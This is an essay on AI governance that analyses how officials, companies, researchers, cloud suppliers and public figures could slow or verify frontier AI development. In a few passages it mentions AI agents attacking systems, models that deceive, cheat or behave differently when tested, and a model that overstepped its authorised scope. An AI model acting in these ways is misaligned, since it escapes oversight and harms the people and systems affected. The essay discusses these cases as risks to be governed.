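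Rules like these can stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman says he regrets voting for stricter export controls on satellites in 1998, because foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites with no American parts. Congress did not let the president relax those controls until 2013. The former congressman fears that chip controls will have the same effect, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

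The satellite example is a good argument for putting an expiry date in the law. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence, because Washington had already relaxed its chip controls and the customers had not come back. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, but Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then.

### What the midterms changed

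In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new members take office on 3 January, so the old Congress will vote on the defence bill if the bill stays on schedule. The election may still have helped the chip measures. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to be the next Speaker, supported them, and Republicans who removed them would have had to fight over them again within weeks.

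Democrats will need Republican support to pass most bills, which take 60 votes in the Senate, or two-thirds of both chambers if the president vetoes them. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan therefore faces a difficult choice over her FRONTIER Act, which would set national safety rules for the most capable models. Her new draft adds audits and disclosure of recursive self-improvement, and would override only state laws that are less strict. Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. The new draft has a higher d, but losing Obernolte would lower s, because the bill needs at least four Republican senators and either Trump's signature or enough Republicans to override his veto.

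Democrats are also arguing about whether to create a new committee to handle AI. Some who are about to lead existing committees worry that it would complicate work already under way, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on them.

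The new chairs' most useful power is the subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. It doesn't require 60 Senate votes or Trump's approval, and many House committees let their chair issue one without a vote. An adviser could ask a chair to subpoena the six companies that signed the White House Accord by the end of February 2027, demanding the name of each company's external auditor and any report the auditor has written. Unlike the accord, a subpoena has legal force. Companies can fight one in court, but refusing to name an auditor they had promised to appoint would be embarrassing.

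### Officials and advisers

Officials can change a great deal within existing law. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began judging applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). In November it issued a rule barring Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Neither change required Congress to act, and a later official could reverse either one just as quickly.

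The table compares four actions officials could take. The values of p come from the earlier ranges for easy changes and contested decisions, and the other entries are rough judgements.

| Act | p | s | d | h | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require incident reports in AI contracts | 0.05 to 0.15 | High, if suppliers want the work | Small | Low | Low |
| Ask developers for earlier access to models | 0.05 to 0.15 | Uncertain, because they can refuse | Larger | Low, if testers keep secrets safe | Low |
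| Fund safety research from an existing budget | 0.05 to 0.15 | Close to 1 | Small, but lasting | Low | Moderate |
| Tighten an export rule | Below 0.05 | High, until someone reverses it | Disputed | Disputed | High |

Governments can use their own purchases to set terms for suppliers that are not in law. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. A purchasing official could add a contract clause requiring suppliers to report within 24 hours any attack their AI agents make on an outside system, even during a test. The clause would cover incidents that California's SB 53 may not.

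Suppliers may ignore such a clause if they think nobody will enforce it. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. According to press reports, the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, but it did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, weeks after the scandal broke. An official who drafts a contract should therefore name the person who will check the reports and let the buyer suspend payment.

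Testing agreements have a similar weakness, as Britain found in September. The institute's directors could still ask for better terms while ministers consider a law. Developers typically provide a model shortly before its public release, when their own staff may already have used it for months to build its successor. By the end of March 2027, the directors could ask each developer for access when internal use begins and for records of what the model did. The records matter because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. If a developer fears leaks of commercial secrets, the institute could do the work on the company's premises.

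Money for safety work is less contested, because good alignment research would be useful both to people who want to slow AI down and to people who want to win the race. In July 2025 the British government launched a research fund called the Alignment Project, with more than £15 million and partners including Amazon, Anthropic and Canada's AI institute, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 more partners had joined, and the AI Security Institute reported £27 million in total funding and 60 projects, an average of at most £450,000 each.

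The cheapest improvement in America may be a larger budget for the federal testing centre. Tripling it would cost another $20 million a year, about 0.002 per cent of the roughly $900 billion that the last defence law authorised. Officials cannot appropriate that money themselves, but they can include it in the budget request, and an agency head can lend the centre staff in the meantime. A larger budget alone will not attract experts who earn far more at AI companies, so the centre would also need permission to hire quickly and pay well.

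Advisers influence what their boss reads before a decision, even though they have no budget or vote. In August 2025 Britain appointed Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, as the prime minister's AI adviser. She got direct access to him and split her time between the two jobs, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). Someone in that position can bring the prime minister a test result and a draft decision on the same day. Other heads of government could copy the arrangement with one appointment, as long as they choose someone who will tell them bad news.

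## What people in industry can do

A chief executive can change next month's training plans without a legislature's approval. But the change affects only that company, and if it causes a delay, rivals may use the time to get ahead.

### Why neither company wants to go first

Suppose companies A and B must each choose between slowing down and racing. Both would rather slow down together than race together, because that would leave more time for safety work, but neither wants to slow down alone. The first number in each cell shows how good the outcome is for A, and the second shows how good it is for B. The numbers are invented.

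| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A company that slows down alone gets 0, because it loses customers and its rival builds the dangerous system anyway. The rival gets 3 rather than 4, because it wins the market but also faces the danger.

Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B will slow down. Slowing is worth 4q to A on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Slowing is better only if q is above two-thirds. If each company thinks the other is equally likely to race or slow down, both will race, even though both would prefer to slow down together.

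Four kinds of change would make it easier for A to slow down.

| Change | Effect on A's payoffs | A should slow if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 67 per cent |
| A acts alone, and this wins it recruits and customers | Slowing alone rises from 0 to 1 | 50 per cent |
| Outside evaluators would soon expose B if it raced in secret | Slowing alone rises from 0 to 1.5, because A could speed up again | 33 per cent |
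| Each promises to slow if the other does, and each can check | Only "both slow" and "both race" remain possible | No minimum |
| A law fines any company that races | Racing falls from 3 to 0 if B slows, and from 2 to −1 if B races | No minimum |

Promises to slow down only if rivals do are easy to make, but they are less likely to take effect as the number of companies grows, because one company that refuses to slow can keep all the others racing. If a company will slow only when all five of its rivals do, and each rival has an independent 90 per cent chance of slowing, the chance that all five slow is 59 per cent.

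Some executives may not want to slow down even if their rivals do. If racing against a slower rival were worth 5 to A instead of 3, A would race whatever it expected B to do, so reassurance about B's plans would not help. Verified promises or a fine would still help, but a fine only works on companies subject to the law, and American law does not reach developers in China.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a procedure based on this reasoning. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work. The other developers hear about the failure and pause related work too. They resume only after someone has analysed the danger, put precautions in place and shown that the models meet agreed safety thresholds. In the simplest version, only public pressure makes developers comply. Stronger versions add an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or a legal duty.

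### What Dario Amodei has done, promised and requested

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

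He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI might go wrong. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's September plan had three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a rule that companies may not train or deploy more capable models until they meet matching safety standards.

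| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Begun in October, with limits | Anthropic and the evaluators |
| Coordination among companies in democracies | Requested | Rival companies and governments |
| Global coordination | Requested; Washington and Beijing have announced an incident channel | Governments |
| Five principles for legislation | Requested | Congress |
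| Delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model | Under way, according to Anthropic | Anthropic alone |
| 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps build the next | Adopted as an experiment, according to Anthropic | Anthropic alone |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Requested | Congress |

The delay moves the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei says its main purposes are to secure the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he says no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if necessary. Anthropic has also paused some model launches. According to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), it has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work,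 is moving more than 100 other employees, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time.

The 14-day wait applies to any new model that advances the frontier. During those two weeks, Anthropic's staff may use the model for safety work but not for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on every frontier developer. He compares the wait to a "control rod" in a nuclear reactor (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*).

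The length of the wait matters most if AI systems ever build their successors without human help. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would limit a company to about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait to six, and a 90-day wait to four. The longer waits would already affect companies today. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, roughly one every month or two, so under a 60-day rule a new model might be unavailable for much of the work on its successor. But researchers could still use the previous model, so the rule would slow the use of AI to build better AI without stopping it.

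### What outside evaluators have confirmed

Before October 2026, outside evaluators usually had little access. METR (2026) disclosed that when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 for the model's September release, it had ten business days of access through Anthropic's programming interface, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much deeper access for a METR team. Amodei had pointed to banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks alongside the staff.

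Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, and that Anthropic had since become more flexible. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing its work on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

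In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that big banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He would still rather have the six than nobody. Krell sells security services, but Anthropic's scale supports his point, since it runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

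METR began investigating Anthropic in August, before the embedded evaluators arrived. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

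Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details would have shown rivals how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His worry is reasonable, but also convenient for a company with trade secrets. The public has to partly trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

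Based on METR's numbers, if Anthropic had made no progress for six weeks of the past year, the length of the delay, its average pace would still have been about 1.7 times the old one. Returning to the old pace would have taken a stop of almost 25 weeks. But the delay may do more for safety than this suggests, because its main purpose is to make the next model harder to steal, and six weeks of security work could achieve a lot.

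The delay itself is much harder to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The post still argues that the schedule changed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where false statements carry legal risk. That is decent evidence that the delay is real, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff are obeying the 14-day rule.

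An adviser could therefore ask Amodei to let METR publish, by 31 January 2027, the date pretraining began, what Anthropic required to be ready first, and any exceptions to the 14-day rule. Amodei could approve this on his own and would give up little by doing so. It would also give other companies a better reason to believe that Anthropic had slowed down, which is the q in the payoff table.

### OpenAI's pauses and its proposed limits

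Sam Altman agreed in September that companies needed to "pace the frontier" and supported giving evaluators access, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. He promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Altman and Greg Brockman say in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. That month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving that release did not stop work on the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra,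 which Britain's AI Security Institute had tested by the end of November.

Altman and Brockman published their essay a few hours after Amodei's. They propose limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, it would have to show that people can still monitor what the models are doing.

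They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. In practice, models predict pieces of words, and companies split words differently, which makes their models' scores hard to compare.

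OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from its internal code. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning (Diario TI, *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*). The essay also leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*).

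OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year, but it did not name a rate. Altman does not need his rivals' agreement to supply the missing details. By the end of February 2027, he could publish the first threshold, the safeguards OpenAI would need before crossing it, and the name of an outside body that would decide whether those safeguards were in place.

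### Why voluntary slowdowns don't last

A company can withdraw a promise as easily as make one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety document, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

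Anthropic's old pledge committed it to slow down even if it ended up with the payoff of 0 in the table. The new policy allows it to race in that case. Executives with a duty to shareholders may find the change sensible, but rivals can no longer count on Anthropic to stop first. The delay announced in November is a partial return to acting alone, since it does not depend on what anyone else does, though Anthropic still decides when the delay ends.

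Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint promise. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition, and a deal to delay new products could look like such an agreement. A safety motive may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support.

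Each company can still slow down by itself, and agreements on how to test models carry less antitrust risk than agreements on when to release them. For anything more, lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. They could submit the request by 28 February 2027 and limit it to one shared waiting period. Trump's officials might refuse, but then Congress would know which exemption the companies needed. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to make developers report on their training runs, also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and it gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims.

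Some rivals show no sign of slowing. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic itself released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a six-week delay by every American developer would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

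Google may be the best company to ask next, because Google DeepMind has supported the call for a slowdown. An adviser could ask Demis Hassabis to adopt the 14-day wait by the end of March 2027 and let an outside evaluator confirm it. He might need approval from his superiors at Google. If he succeeded, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI would have one fewer rival to cite as a reason against waiting.

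### Too self-interested, or too timid

In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that favour established companies. Others made the same charge after Amodei's November essay. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, says that regulation designed for companies with large legal teams lets those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker reports that he also complained that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it.

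The usual reply is that laws such as SB 53 use revenue thresholds to spare small companies, although, according to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that this frees them from extra burdens. Amodei's other positions also don't fit the charge well. He opposes having Congress override stricter state laws or shield AI companies from lawsuits, both of which a company seeking protection would normally want. The 60- to 90-day wait would most burden companies that already use AI heavily to build AI, including his own.

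Sacks may still be right about some effects. A new competitor with a lot of money but little revenue could struggle with audits that Anthropic finds routine, and auditors might come to treat Anthropic's methods as the standard. Legislators can reduce that danger by basing duties on what a model can do and by having a public body choose the evaluators. Le Pogam's worry about officials applies to Trump's administration as much as to any future regulator. It is harder to answer, though court review and expiry dates would help.

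Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, has nearly the opposite complaint. He supports most of Amodei's proposals but thinks they fall far short. He says companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much, and that Anthropic has already written a safety framework for SB 53 alongside its own policy. He thinks tests and audits need some power to stop a company. He also thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full employee-like access they promised, because letting outsiders see valuable secrets is expensive and annoying.

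Mowshowitz disagrees more deeply with Anthropic's strategy. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, which is a bad trade-off if even the best practices are inadequate. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined.

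Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason depends on what China does, so Amodei would probably reject even a universal pause, and he should say so plainly. Mowshowitz is right to ask how Amodei would find out that he was wrong. Amodei could answer by publishing which results would make Anthropic stop, before it starts training in January.

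### What senior researchers can do

Companies depend on a small number of senior researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. In 2023 OpenAI's staff brought back their chief executive by threatening to leave. Researchers could use the same power for safety, though so far they have mostly used it to make requests of the government.

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* collected signatures from 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and Thinking Machines' chief scientist John Schulman. The signatories warned that automated AI research could move faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing such research.

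The request names a government and an effort, but no official, deadline or budget. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, rather than a slowdown now. That probably helped attract signatures from competing companies, and the tools would be useful to people who disagree about whether to use them. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics accused the signatories of regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China, and asked why an industry wanted Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

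The question is fair to Amodei, who runs a company, but less fair to an engineer who doesn't. One company also can't build a system that verifies what its competitors and China are doing. But Schulman wanted developers to start designing such systems before the government got involved.

Several signatories went further in the following months. In September Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Amodei published his first essay a week later and took its title from the letter. But the Hugging Face investigation came out between the letter and the essays, and would probably have prompted calls for caution even without the letter. The government's closest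 response so far is the incident channel and dialogue with China, which is not a programme to build pacing tools.

Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, both signed the letter and could begin such a programme themselves. By 31 March 2027, each could let METR measure his company's best internal model on the same unpublished text. METR could remove one obstacle to comparing the models by scoring them per character instead of per word-piece. If the exact scores are too sensitive, METR could publish only whether each model had passed an agreed level. Amodei has welcomed OpenAI's metric as a step towards a common measure, so Kaplan would not be going against his chief executive. Both companies would need antitrust advice first.

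Less senior researchers have an easier option. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has a stake in this claim, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name a practice just to fit in at Anthropic. But an honest email to a company they turned down takes five minutes, and the company has an obvious reason to read it.

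### What chip and cloud suppliers can do

Developers need chips to train large models, and many of them rent the data centres that house the chips. Chip suppliers and data centre owners could therefore help verify that developers are keeping to a slowdown, even though these companies usually earn more when developers race.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the call to slow down, so an adviser should look for something he might do for other reasons. Congress may soon require a way to track exported chips, and Nvidia already makes some foreign customers use software that can do this. Huang could publish the software's design by 31 March 2027 and pay outside security researchers to try to defeat it. If they failed, the software would help Nvidia keep its export licences and help governments enforce a later agreement on training runs. Publishing the design might help smugglers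 look for weaknesses, so Nvidia should first give the researchers a few months to find them, and should fix any they find before it releases the details.

Cloud companies could help check whether Anthropic really delayed its training, a question raised by Tech Trenches. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047, would keep 50,000 chips busy for about 58 days if each managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Any supplier would notice a customer using that many chips for that long. Anthropic has trained models on computers from Amazon and Google, so both should have useful records.

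An adviser could ask Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, to give METR, by 31 January 2027 and with Anthropic's written consent, the records that would show when Anthropic's next large training run began. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have to consent because Amazon owes its customers confidentiality. If he refused, other companies would have reason to doubt that Anthropic had delayed the run. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic and also competes with it, so METR should see the records themselves, not just a statement from Amazon.

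The records would show how many chips Anthropic used and when, but not what the chips were doing. METR's staff inside the company could compare the records with Anthropic's own logs. The staff would need records from every supplier, because Anthropic could otherwise move the work to a different cloud. This method works only for companies that rent their computers. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, so Hassabis would have to let evaluators in to check a pause at Google DeepMind.

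## What journalists and public figures can do

Journalists and public figures are the hardest people to advise because almost anything they do about AI looks like persuasion. A newspaper editor or a film star mostly decides what other people hear about, and somebody else then has to act, whereas an executive can delay a training run and a cloud supplier can hand over its records.

A film star who says that AI frightens her raises general concern. Public figures can also direct attention to something specific. A reporter can expose a fact that a company will have to answer for, an interviewer can question the person who makes the decision, and a pastor can ask a congregation to take one particular action.

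### What news coverage changes

Editors cover what their readers already care about, so it is hard to tell whether coverage causes public interest or follows it. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, got around this by persuading news outlets to publish articles at randomly chosen times. They recruited 48 outlets, most of them small, and 33 took part in the main experiment. In each of 35 trials, two to five outlets prepared articles on one subject within a broad area such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks they expected to be quiet and chose at random which week would get the articles.

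On the first day, the articles raised the number of Twitter posts about the broad policy area by 19.4 per cent. Over the week they produced about 13,000 extra posts, equal to 62.7 per cent of an ordinary day's posts but only 10.4 per cent of a week's. The effect had vanished by the sixth day. The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view in the articles, and Democrats and Republicans responded about equally.

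About three small outlets can therefore change what Americans discuss for most of a week. But the researchers counted only posts, not laws or company decisions, and none of their 11 policy areas was AI. The articles also competed with little other news, which would not be true of an article about AI in December 2026.

### Angelina Jolie's blood test

On 14 May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* that she had had both breasts removed. A blood test had shown that she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer.

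In *Do celebrity endorsements matter?* (2016), Sunita Desai and Anupam Jena studied the insurance claims of more than nine million American women. In the 15 working days after the article, the daily rate of BRCA tests was 64 per cent higher than in the 15 working days before it. They found no such rise in the same weeks of 2012. They estimated that the article led to about 4,500 extra tests in those three weeks, at a cost of $13.5 million.

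Many of the extra tests probably went to women with little need for them. The share of tested women who had a mastectomy within 60 days fell from 10 to 7 per cent, and the overall mastectomy rate did not change in the following months. But surgery can take longer than that to arrange, and Evans, Wisely and colleagues (2015) found more preventive mastectomies among high-risk women in Manchester in *Longer term effects of the Angelina Jolie effect*.

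Australians responded too. *The Angelina Jolie effect* reports that referrals to family cancer centres in three states tripled from about 90 a week. It also points out that news stories often raise demand for a health service briefly but rarely for long.

### Oprah Winfrey's endorsement

The talk show host Oprah Winfrey endorsed Barack Obama in May 2007, before the Democratic primaries in which he faced Hillary Clinton. She had never endorsed a candidate before. *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?* (Garthwaite and Moore, 2012) compared 2,610 counties, using 2005 subscriptions to her magazine to estimate where her fans lived. After adjusting for race, age, income and many other factors, it found that in states with primary elections, 10 per cent more subscriptions were associated with a vote share for Obama that was 0.34 percentage points higher.

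One study estimated that Oprah Winfrey's endorsement won Barack Obama about a million votes in the 2008 Democratic primaries, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 420,000 to 1.6 million. Obama led Hillary Clinton by about 279,000 votes in the states the study covered, although delegates, not the popular vote, decided the nomination.

Winfrey's readers might have preferred Obama even without her endorsement, and the study's checks for this vary in quality. Subscriptions did not predict his vote in the 2004 Illinois Senate primary. But that test covered only 102 counties, and the method found no clear effect in the same counties in 2008 either, so it could easily have missed an existing preference. The donation evidence is better. After the endorsement, the number of people giving to Obama rose more in the counties with the most subscribers, and the study found no such effect when it repeated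 the test with a false endorsement date two months earlier.

Garthwaite and Moore think their estimate is probably an upper limit for celebrities, because few are as popular as Winfrey. The 2008 choice was also unusually easy to influence. In 2024, when Winfrey endorsed Kamala Harris against Donald Trump, Garthwaite told Northwestern University that the two candidates in 2008 had differed more as people than on policy.

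Jolie's readers could ask a doctor for a particular test, and Winfrey's fans could vote on a known day. Followers of Winfrey's book club only had to buy a book, and *Anna Karenina* went from about 12,000 copies sold in the three months before she chose it to 643,000 in the three months after. Someone who hears a famous person warn about AI has no similar step to take, so the famous person needs to find a useful one before speaking.

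### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign its exit agreement, although he expected to lose shares that he estimated at about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024) that so few former employees criticised OpenAI because the agreement banned them from doing so for life. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the agreement later, could lose shares they had already earned. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Kokotajlo had not signed, so he could publicly confirm what refusing had cost him.

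OpenAI changed its position within a week:

- After the story appeared, a spokesperson told Piper that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's earned shares for refusing to sign and never would. People close to the company told her this was a change of policy.
- On 18 May Sam Altman admitted that the documents had contained such a clause. He apologised and said he had not known about it.
- On 22 May Piper published a second story, based on leaked documents. Some former employees had been given only seven days to sign, according to an extract in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. One document from April 2023 carried Altman's signature, as Business Insider reported, though signing a document doesn't prove that he had read every clause.
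- On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares or enforce the ban on criticism. It kept an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other, according to NBC Los Angeles.

Piper had a document, so OpenAI could not dismiss the story as opinion. Altman ran the company that had written the contract, and he could change it without a new law or a rival's agreement. His current staff had a personal interest in the contract because they would face the same one when they left. They questioned him and other executives about it at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Six months earlier, those staff had shown they could overturn a board decision.

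OpenAI might have changed its standard contract anyway. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told employees that his team had noticed the problem about a month before, according to an extract Hasnain posted from the second story. The story also appeared in a bad week for OpenAI, just after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on long-term risk, had resigned. But the company had used the clause since 2019, and without the publicity it would have had much less reason to release people who had already signed.

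OpenAI also gave up little by making the change. Altman would have had far more reason to resist a story that pressed the company to train models more slowly, because that would have threatened its revenue and its lead. The new policy made it easier for people who had seen problems inside the company to describe them, but it did not make any model safer by itself. In April 2025, 12 former employees supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in a court filing. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, alleged that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a rival, and it is unclear whether he would have stayed silent under the old contract.

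In June 2024 a group of current and former employees, including Kokotajlo, complained more broadly that OpenAI was racing recklessly towards human-level AI. The complaint gave few details, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out, and OpenAI had no single document it could withdraw in response.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Prince Harry and the musician will.i.am signed, as did Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 100,000 other people also signed.

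The statement goes much further than the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which only called the danger a priority. A ban is a definite policy, and people could see whether a country had adopted one. But the statement names no government, legal power or deadline, so it fails three of the five tests. The request is also the same for everyone. Bannon, for example, could have used his daily programme, which many Trump supporters follow, to ask the president for something specific.

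News organisations around the world covered the launch, and the names got much of the attention. The institute also released a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. An organisation that campaigns for a ban paid for the poll, and few people would object to the words "proven safe". The researchers finished the interviews before the launch, so the result cannot show that the statement changed anyone's mind.

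The coverage and the signatures are easy to trace to the statement, but no law or company decision is. Legislators in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence in September 2026, but ControlAI had been asking for a ban before the statement appeared. The statement may have helped less visibly, by showing politicians in both American parties that they would not be alone in supporting a ban. An adviser could find out by asking the bills' sponsors whether any signature had mattered to them.

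### Three requests

An adviser could put these requests to three people who have large audiences and different ways of using them:

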